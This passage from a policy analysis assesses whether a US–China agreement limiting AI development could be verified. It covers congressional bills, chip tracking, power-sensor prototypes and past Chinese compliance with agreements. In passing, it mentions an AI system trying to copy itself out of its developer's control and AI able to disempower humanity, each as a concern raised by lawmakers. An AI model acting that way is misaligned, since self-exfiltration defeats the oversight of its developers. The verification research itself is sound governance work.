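These exchanges were about how dangerous AI is and how much American law should restrict it. They do not show that either party supported Beall's deal or had views on verifying one. But they are relevant to whether members might want a deal, because a limit on China is more attractive to someone who thinks the race itself could end in disaster. Johnson's question shows why members might hesitate, since even a member who takes safety seriously may worry that safety measures would slow development.

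### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would set much stricter limits. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements to keep anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, according to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Congress has not passed the bill.

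Congress can tell the executive branch what to seek, but it cannot make China agree, so any right to check Chinese laboratories would have to come from the agreements themselves. How hard the checking is would depend largely on how the agreements define what they ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The definition covers any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

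This definition would be hard to use in an agreement with China. Inspectors would have to test Chinese models and then judge what engineers could turn them into. China would presumably want the agreement to protect its government as well as the American one. A cap on compute would be easier to check, but it would not cover exactly the same systems.

The bill's pause would end when the American regulator was ready, whatever China did. So Sanders and Casar do not treat verification as a condition for American restraint. Vance and Bessent would presumably object that the United States would be pausing alone, its worst outcome in the two-player game described earlier.

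That objection is weaker if American companies are a large part of the danger. Suppose again that both countries value a loss of control at −10, and that an American pause would halve the chance of one. The United States would then do better by pausing alone than by racing if the chance of disaster in a full race exceeded about 15%. At 20%, racing is worth −0.4 and pausing alone is worth −0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much an American pause would reduce the risk. The reduction might be very small if Chinese developers quickly caught up and took the same risks.

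The bill's regulator would monitor frontier models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The regulator could not impose these penalties on a laboratory in Beijing, but it could collect the records that the United States would need to prove to China that it was complying with an agreement. No voluntary testing scheme can guarantee that those records would be collected.

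Sanders had already proposed a limit that would be much easier to observe. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would ban the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's most serious dangers, which would give other governments a reason to pass such laws. It would not show whether those governments enforced their laws, so a country could qualify for chips with a law that its developers ignored.

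The sponsors describe their ban in worldwide terms rather than as a policy toward China. Casar did address China in the letter of 18 September, in which he and the other House Democrats wrote that the US and China disagree about a lot but are "vulnerable to the same AI risks".

In November, Casar called a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). This ban would leave more of the industry free to operate, but it might not make a Chinese violation easier to detect, because researchers can use the same computers whether people or AI systems direct the experiments. Casar's position also directly conflicts with that of Banks, who wants America to build such AI first.

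### Republican support for parts of a checked agreement

No Republican signed the senators' letter, but some Republicans have supported measures that a checked agreement would need. On 24 September, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, who lead the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus in the House, wrote to Trump with the caucus's AI working group. They called for stronger US–China coordination on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for using AI in cyberattacks on critical American infrastructure (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026).

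The United States could punish a cyberattack that it traced to China even without an AI agreement, so consequences for cyberattacks differ from consequences for breaking an agreement. Still, Fitzpatrick's support shows that shared testing and incident reporting can attract a Republican who also wants the United States to keep its lead.

Senator Jim Banks opposes AI arms control, but in the letter his office released, he asked the administration some questions that matter for any agreement. He asked which incidents American companies should have to report immediately. His examples included the theft of a model and an AI system trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. He also asked how well voluntary agreements would work if a company decided not to share information for financial or political reasons. Without that information, the US government could not reliably warn China about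 an American accident or show that American companies were following shared rules.

Republicans have also backed a tool for monitoring chips. A bill from Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to include location tracking and exporters to notify the government if someone diverted or tampered with a chip. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to add Cotton's bill to the annual defense bill, but in September that was delayed until after the elections.

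Cotton's bill is meant to enforce American export controls, and China would not have to agree to it. But inspectors checking a cap on compute would need to know where the chips were, and tracking could help them find the American ones. Tracking would not cover Chinese-made chips or show what anyone was using a chip for. An industry group whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI joined others in opposing the bill, arguing that even the impression of more US government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. The same fear could make companies resist trackers used to verify an agreement.

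Export controls also create a conflict for Democrats who want an agreement. On the day of the senators' letter, Warren joined Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, in pressing Republicans for votes on tighter controls. She said Congress should set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China with technology executives at the table. But China might ask for looser controls in return for accepting inspectors, and Trump could not offer that if Congress had fixed the controls in law. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the president relax specific controls once China had accepted specific checks. That would also give China a reason to keep cooperating with the inspectors.

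### Trump's remarks in favor of guardrails

Trump has sometimes welcomed guardrails, but in vague terms. On 15 May 2026, as he flew home from Beijing, he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked which kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. He may have meant the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had described the day before, or he may have had nothing specific in mind. Either way, he did not commit to a limit or to a way of checking one.

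In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He did not ask for a verified limit, but his remark is compatible with one. If both countries accepted the same limit and the United States could confirm that China was complying, it would have less reason to fear falling behind.

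The condition is also weaker than what he said in September, when he wanted the United States to stay ahead, because a country can lose its lead without falling far behind. But the wording is weak evidence of a change in policy. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Checks strong enough to enforce a cap would require substantial regulation in both countries.

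### The biological weapons proposal

Trump's most direct endorsement of verification was about biological weapons, not AI. On 23 September 2025, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". That system would use AI to check compliance with the convention, so the proposal does not show that Trump would let other countries check American AI or that he believes the United States could check China's.

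The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Critics of AI agreements now make much the same arguments. Both fields also involve equipment with legitimate uses. A laboratory that makes vaccines, for example, can use some of the same machines to make a weapon.

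An AI system might help by searching research papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a secret weapons program. Human analysts would still have to decide whether a suspicious purchase was for weapons or ordinary medical research. Trump did not explain how his system would work or what would happen to a country it caught.

Other governments would probably trust such a system only if their own experts could examine it. China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model it could not study. If the administration built the system, it would have to decide how much of a powerful model to show foreign experts. An agreement to inspect frontier models would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

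### What each proposal would commit the United States to

Some proposals are more specific than others. The table includes only proposals for a limit, a check or some kind of guardrail.

| Proposal | Limit | Check | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' letter, September 2026 | Shared standards, and possibly a mutual pause | "Technological verification" for negotiators to work out | No penalty in the published extracts |
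| Beall's testimony, June 2025 | Some restriction on superintelligence | "Appropriate verification measures" | Not stated |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | A pause in the United States and a worldwide ban on superintelligence | A US regulator at home, and whatever future agreements allow abroad | Prison and corporate penalties under US law |
| Trump's remark, November 2026 | Guardrails that do not leave the United States far behind | Not stated | Not stated |
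| Trump's UN speech, September 2025 | The existing ban on biological weapons | An AI verification system | Not stated |

The last column matters because detection alone does not deter a government that expects no response. In the original game, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time exceeded 50%, assuming the honest side always went back to racing when it caught a violation. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of violations, but the honest side responds to only 60% of those. A cheater then has a 48% chance of facing a response, so cheating still leaves a government slightly better off than complying.

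The senators could accept less accurate checks if they also proposed a severe and credible penalty. If the honest side always responded to detected cheating, and its response left the cheater with a payoff of 0 instead of the 2 it would get from an open race, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded 25%.

American leaders would need to settle on that penalty before signing. Otherwise they might spend months arguing about ambiguous evidence while China moved ahead. They could agree, for example, to resume development immediately, but American companies might need time to restart large training runs after a long pause. They could also agree to cut off chip sales, but that threat works only if China wants to buy the chips. In May 2026, Trump said China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip because it wanted to develop its own. Roll Call reported that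 H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter.

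## Could the United States detect cheating?

A country could break a limit on AI training in a secret data center or in one that other countries already know about. Satellites might find a secret data center, but satellite images of a known one show almost nothing about what its chips are computing.

In the Safe AI Forum paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western scholars, sort the possible checks into three approaches that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors and whistleblowers fit most naturally under oversight, records that an outsider can test under proof, and the tracking of chips, buildings and electricity under infrastructure. They write that the methods "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. In September, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment more bluntly called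 the science of verification "nascent" in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026).

### A training run of 10^27 operations

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of 10^27 operations (a one followed by 27 zeros), and China tries one in secret. Its chips each sustain 4×10^14 operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 chip manages at 40% of its rated speed. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips it needs is:

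10^27 / (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 290,000

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 400 megawatts, which is what roughly 340,000 American homes use. The newest chips might halve that.

A site this large is hard to hide even before it starts running. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which is larger still, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A secret Chinese equivalent would also need heavy power lines, a large cooling system and hundreds of thousands of scarce chips.

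A cheater willing to take longer could use a smaller data center. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts could perform the same 10^27 operations in two years, using less precise arithmetic that doubles each chip's speed. At today's rate of progress, a run that lasts longer than about four and a half months falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. But if an agreement slowed progress everywhere, slow, small-scale cheating would become more attractive, and Parshall estimates that a two-year run could be worthwhile.

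The size of the site also depends on where negotiators set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one, by Scher and colleagues, at 10^24. The table applies the example's assumptions to each limit.

| Size of the secret run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What a satellite might see |
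|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 MW | Cooling towers on a surprisingly small building |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 MW | About three shipping containers |

The strictest limit is therefore the hardest to check from outside, so a government that wanted a low limit for safety would have to rely much more on inspectors and informants.

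### Finding a secret site

Analysts who search satellite images for data centers look for cleared land, new power connections and, above all, cooling equipment, since data centers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. They use building permits and company documents to work out who owns a site and how large it will be. Epoch AI, a research group, also uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site is running. The United States could not fly drones over China without permission and would find fewer useful permits there, so it would depend more on satellites and spies.

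This method already works for large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data center. Researchers can therefore study some Chinese facilities without access to secret intelligence.

Cooling equipment can reveal a data center because one with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters but gives off as much heat as a far larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on ordinary buildings, and 100 chips fit in a container with no noticeable cooling outside.

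That 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect that hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. The site in the example is about three times larger than the top of that range.

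A cheater could also put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the increase would attract attention unless the factory used at least five times as much electricity as the chips. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide 32 megawatts. Hiding 400 megawatts would require a factory that used 2,000 megawatts, and very few factories anywhere use that much.

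Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. A utility measures the power entering a branch of its network and subtracts the total recorded by customers' meters on that branch. If the difference is larger than normal losses, someone is drawing unmetered power. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the growers and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s.

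But BC Hydro was looking for criminals on its own network. Parshall's study covers the American grid and assumes that the meters are honest. The United States could not read Chinese meters unless China shared the data, and a government hiding a data center could falsify the readings or generate the power separately. Power monitoring is a proven way for a government to police its own territory, but nobody has tried using it to check another government.

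### Accounting for the chips

Inspectors could also track AI chips. They would record each new chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and delivery, and confirm that it had arrived in a registered data center. During later visits, they would compare the serial numbers in the building with the register. A missing chip would prompt an investigation, even if nobody knew where it had gone.

The chip industry is unusually well suited to tracking because a few companies control key steps in production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialized packaging. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could cover all new chips with today's technology, since in the worst case governments could halt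 production at any plant they could not monitor. China has its own chipmaker, SMIC, so inspectors would need access there too.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The secret run in the example would need 290,000 chips, about a quarter of that number. Chip records alone could not rule out such a run today, although a satellite would probably find the building that housed the chips.

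Each side could begin by declaring the chips it already had, as the United States and the Soviet Union declared their missiles under the INF Treaty. False declarations would be hard to expose at first. But if inspectors tracked all new production, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would become less useful as chips improved. No international register of chips exists yet, though the tracking in Cotton's bill could provide part of one.

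### Checking what known chips are doing

A cheater could avoid most of these methods by using a data center it had already declared. A data center with 290,000 chips looks the same from above whether it is used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. To tell the difference, the United States would need people or devices inside the building, or informants who worked there.

Inspectors could count the chips, examine how cables connect them, question employees and compare the developer's records with what they saw. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under these conditions to a plane trying to take off without air traffic control noticing. The comparison is plausible for a large run in a building where inspectors work every day, but much less so for a run in a building they don't know about.

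*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed permanent inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Surprise inspections of undeclared sites are less tested. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

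A data center shutdown is the easiest thing for inspectors to confirm. If a pause required China to turn off certain data centers, inspectors could monitor their power supply without learning anything about Chinese software. Verification is harder when an agreement lets a data center keep serving customers but forbids it to train new models, as most versions of a pause probably would.

Training records could help inspectors detect cheating. In one scheme, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the training code and data. Inspectors repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on chips that both sides trust. If they get the same result, the record of that stretch is probably genuine. They then add up all the recorded work and compare it with what the developer's chips could have done in the same period. A large gap would suggest that the developer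 had left some work out of the records.

The two sides would have to check for cheating without giving away their models. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its data. So this idea has supporters in China as well as the United States. But a proof about one computer cannot show that there isn't another somewhere else, so the two sides would still need satellites, chip registers or informants to look for what a government had not declared.

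*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, examines six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use outside devices, which either copy the data that passes between chips or measure physical signals such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But they expect a determined government could get around the chip features and outside devices until engineers make substantial progress.

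### Prototypes of a power sensor

Outside sensors have advanced quickly in 2026. They work because power use during a large training run follows a regular cycle. About once a second, the chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. A system that answers customers' questions has no such cycle, because requests arrive at random.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could pick up this rhythm. When the operator was not trying to hide training, their method caught at least 96% of runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs. In small tests, that disguise also required about two to four times as much compute to train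 an equally good model.

Those results would more than meet the threshold in the two-player game, where cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passed 50%. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and measurements from real data centers may be noisier. Other equipment with a similar pattern of power use could also cause false alarms.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on real hardware, though with only one chip and a very small model. A sensor clamped to the chip's power cable first recorded the current during the operator's declared work. Software then looked for current patterns that did not resemble those recordings. The software detected all 188 episodes of training that the experimenter had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost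 nine hours.

The experiment also showed that if the operator secretly ran training while the verifier was making the first recordings, the software could learn to treat training as normal. It then missed hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors could detect some of these failures, but not all, by running a known training job and checking that the alarm went off. China and the United States would therefore need to supervise the first recordings as carefully as the later monitoring.

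Engineers are now building larger prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for repeating AI work on a rack of Nvidia chips, which holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data center. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures. These accounts come from the developers themselves. Prototypes of the sensors and recording systems exist, but a government could not rely on them in a treaty today.

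### Whistleblowers and spies

Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. A program would give employees a secure way to report a secret project and a reason to take the risk. Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model, since it pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes asylum for informants and their families, which would matter more than money to someone in China, who might never be able to spend a reward.

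A large secret project would involve many people whom the United States could approach for information. Builders, electricians and technicians would all know that the site existed, even if few knew its purpose. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable models. If several well-known ones stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, intelligence agencies would probably notice.

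Informants are the most widely applicable method of detecting cheating, since they can report on anything from a hidden chip to an illegal order. They are also the least predictable, and it is impossible to say how often they would work. For eight years, Soviet secrecy kept the American public from learning how Perimeter, the semi-automatic nuclear system, worked. A loyal workforce could keep a data center secret too, and automation might reduce the number of people who needed to know.

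### How the evidence weakens over time

The example assumed that all the chips were in one place, which is normally necessary because they exchange updates constantly. In distributed training, each group of chips works on its own copy of the model for a while, and the groups then combine their results over ordinary network connections. Parshall estimates that a two-year run of 10^27 operations could use 12 sites with about 2,000 chips each, or about 1,300 sites with 16 chips each. None of these sites would be large enough for satellites to find reliably.

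But every additional site gives inspectors another chance. Suppose that a cheater hides chips at *h* sites among *N* buildings that could plausibly hold them, and inspectors visit *n* of those buildings at random. The chance that they miss every site is roughly:

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*h*

Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 chips. If a run of 10^27 operations used 1,300 of them, inspectors would need fewer than 300 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those sites within two years. That is close to the number of inspections in the first year of the INF Treaty. For the same chance of detecting a run of 10^26 operations, which would use about 130 sites, inspectors would need about 2,600 visits a year. For a run of 10^25, they would need about 24,000.

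These figures are optimistic for inspectors in China. If the smallest groups of chips were hidden only in the largest buildings, the first figure would rise to about 800 visits a year. It would double if inspectors missed half of the hidden chips in the buildings they visited, and double again if China had twice as many suitable buildings. The total would then be about 3,200 visits a year, or 14 times the INF figure. That many inspections would be possible in principle, but no country has accepted anything like it from a rival.

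*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training leaves a gap in existing proposals, but that chip registers, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence could together close it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is stronger against a limit of 10^24 operations than against one of 10^27, because the lower limit would cover far more ordinary computers.

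Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the power needed to match the example's model after *t* years is:

400 / *g*^*t* megawatts

Parshall cites a current rate of about 3. At that rate, the site would need only 15 megawatts after three years, and a few months later it would need less than 10 megawatts, the minimum that satellites reliably find. If restrictions on research cut the rate to 1.5, as Rahman assumes, the drop below 10 megawatts would take about nine years. Each time negotiators lowered the limit to keep up, violations would become harder to see.

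Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that this can add new abilities without a new training run. A country could therefore obey a training limit and still make its AI more capable. Its data centers would use more power, but a sensor that distinguishes training from ordinary use would correctly report no training. An agreement meant to stop this would have to limit total chip use, including uses that millions of customers depend on.

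The United States would also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep buying chips. A cheater with more chips can advance faster, so the other side has less time to respond. In one example, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months. Both countries would have reason to keep that agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much. The figures depend on assumptions about what each government values. Negotiators could slow the loss of response time by limiting chip production as well as training.

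### Promises that leave little evidence

A ban on research would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher describes clusters that small as effectively undetectable. Researchers need larger experiments to find out whether an idea works at full scale, so inspectors might catch the later stages. Inspectors could also interview researchers or use AI to screen a company's code for forbidden work, though AI screening is still only a proposal.

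Rules about testing fall in between. When a Chinese company releases a model for download, American experts can run the tests themselves. They cannot do so before the release, or at all if the company keeps the model on its own servers. In those cases they would need proof that the model in use was the one that had passed, which is one of the claims Amodo wants its tools to support.

The pledge to keep humans in military decisions would be among the hardest to verify. A system that chooses targets may run on a computer inside a vehicle, and a change in its settings could remove the human from the decision without a new building, more chips or any noticeable increase in electricity use. Even if inspectors watched an exercise in which officers approved every strike, the army could change the software the next day. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that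 countries could verify many agreements about data centers without speculative new technology, but that there are severe barriers to verifying agreements about AI in weapons and mobile devices.

Daley explains the difference with an older comparison between missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. He places large AI data centers between the two because they are easy to see but have many uses. Military AI software is more like the fermenter, but it is also invisible from outside.

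The next table compares what the United States could learn about each kind of promise.

| Promise | What it could learn without China's help | What it would need from China | Readiness of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new sites for training runs of 10^27 operations | Probably whether a single large site exists | Access to suspicious buildings | Satellites in use now |
| No such runs in known data centers | Very little, except from informants | Inspectors, records or sensors inside | Inspectors ready, devices at prototype stage |
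| No runs above 10^24 operations | Very little, except from informants | A full chip register and frequent inspections | Register not built |
| Shutdown of listed data centers | Probably whether a large site is still giving off heat | Inspectors at the power supply | Ready |
| No research on certain methods | What researchers publish or leak | Interviews and access to code | Interviews ready, code screening untested |
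| Safety tests before release | Test results for downloadable models, after release | Proof of which model passed | Prototype stage |
| Humans in military decisions | Almost nothing | Trustworthy records from command systems | Not built |

### Which official claims hold up

The United States could probably detect a new 400-megawatt site on its own, and inspectors could confirm that a data center had shut down, so McGuire's statement that any AI agreement "would be impossible to verify" is too broad. His claim is much stronger for a low limit on training, a ban on small experiments or a rule about how an army uses its software. He is also right that improved methods keep reducing the need for computing power, which is the best reason to expect that a limit on training would become harder to verify.

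The NSCAI's 2021 judgement about autonomous weapons has held up better. Advances in verification since then mostly concern large groups of chips in data centers, and none of them lets an outsider see who approved a missile strike. Until someone creates the records the commission proposed, in a form both armies would trust, the pledge Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit will remain a declaratory commitment.

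Kahl was right that observing a technology "laced into everything" differs from counting bombers on a runway, but the difference matters less for the largest training runs, which take place in a limited number of enormous buildings. Banks had good reason to write that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, though that does not mean that monitoring would fail.

Supporters of an agreement have also assumed too much. The seventeen senators asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", but the technology to verify many possible terms does not exist. Beall's idea depends even more on unfinished tools, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training on the same chips. The sensors Kimpson tested can detect that a chip is being used for training, but not whether the result will be a better translation program or a step toward superintelligence.

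Officials on both sides have also not said how much doubt they would accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

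## Would either government keep its word and accept checks?

Good detection achieves little if China signs an agreement it intends to break, or if either government refuses to let inspectors in. American officials who doubt China's word cite its hacking of companies, its trade promises and its habit of breaking off talks. The record is poor, but these cases went wrong for different reasons, only some of which would apply to an AI agreement.

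### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that stole trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), ministers would meet twice a year and set up a hotline, mainly to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. The two governments did not arrange for anyone to count thefts.

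The pledge required much more of China than of the United States. When Obama announced it, he said his government did not spy for commercial gain (official record of the Obama administration, 2015). Such spying had been profitable for China, whereas the Lima statement on nuclear weapons covered something neither country wanted to do.

FireEye, a private security firm, did most of the public measuring. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counts 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. The monthly count was over 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. The count fell by more than 90%, but nearly half of the drop came before the pledge.

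Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise. FireEye attributed the decline in cyber-espionage less to the pledge than to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hackers and pressure from Washington, which had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was openly considering sanctions just before Xi's visit.

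The numbers also cover only the break-ins that FireEye could see. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies after the pledge, and others may have become better at hiding. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) later suggested, as one explanation for the return of commercial hacking, that Beijing never meant to stop and only wanted to avoid getting caught.

Even proof of a theft might not have shown a violation, because the pledge depended on what a government knew and intended. FireEye watched hackers collect files on navigation technology, but it could not tell whether the files were meant to help a civilian company or guide a missile without seeing how they were used. It also could not tell how far the government directed each group, since the hackers included soldiers, contractors, criminals and volunteers.

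In 2018 American agencies gave different accounts of China's compliance. The US Trade Representative reported that spring that China had violated the pledge. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Asked in November whether China was in violation, Rob Joyce, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said "We think they are." But he added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that the question was not black and white, Reuters reported.

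Officials also cite intrusions that the pledge never covered. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that planted hackers inside American power, water and communications networks, was apparently preparing for sabotage rather than stealing designs for Chinese companies. Lohn (2026), a cybersecurity researcher who testified to the US–China commission in April, said he now heard "less optimism about any ideological restraint". He described hacking as one of several ways China acquires American technology. For example, it also buys data from brokers and collects it through Chinese-made cars and drones. A government that gives up one of these methods can still use the others.

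The 2015 case suggests that China responds to exposure and threatened penalties, at least for a few years. It also shows how not to write an AI agreement, since a promise to keep humans "involved" in military decisions would lead to the same arguments as the 2015 pledge. Showing that China had broken a limit on the number of chips in a building would not require proving what Xi knew.

### The Phase One trade deal

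In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of about $500 billion. Monitoring was easy because both governments publish trade statistics. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought about 58% of that total. This was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

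It is hard to say how much of this was bad faith. The targets were very ambitious, and the pandemic, which began within weeks of the signing, nearly stopped Chinese tourism to the United States and reduced demand for aircraft. A promise not to do a large training run would be easier to keep, since it doesn't depend on customers, harvests or air travel.

The American response is more worrying. The agreement allowed the United States to take measures such as new tariffs if consultations failed. The Biden administration complained to Beijing about the shortfall but did not impose new tariffs in response. Although a violation was almost certain to be detected, the penalty was close to zero, so the agreement did little to deter one.

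The Trump administration has since accepted another purchase promise from China, which the White House says will buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. A critical Senate Banking Committee paper points out that this is nearly 30% less than in 2024 and that China has not publicly confirmed the figure. If China buys less, the two governments may disagree about what it promised before they can discuss whether it complied. They could have the same dispute over the Shenzhen pledge on military AI.

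### The suspension of nuclear talks

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first talks on nuclear arms control in about five years. The Americans wanted, among other things, advance notice of missile launches, which the White House had already listed as a priority in its 2015 fact sheet. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it had suspended discussion of a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A State Department spokesman accused China of following Russia in refusing to separate arms control from other disputes.

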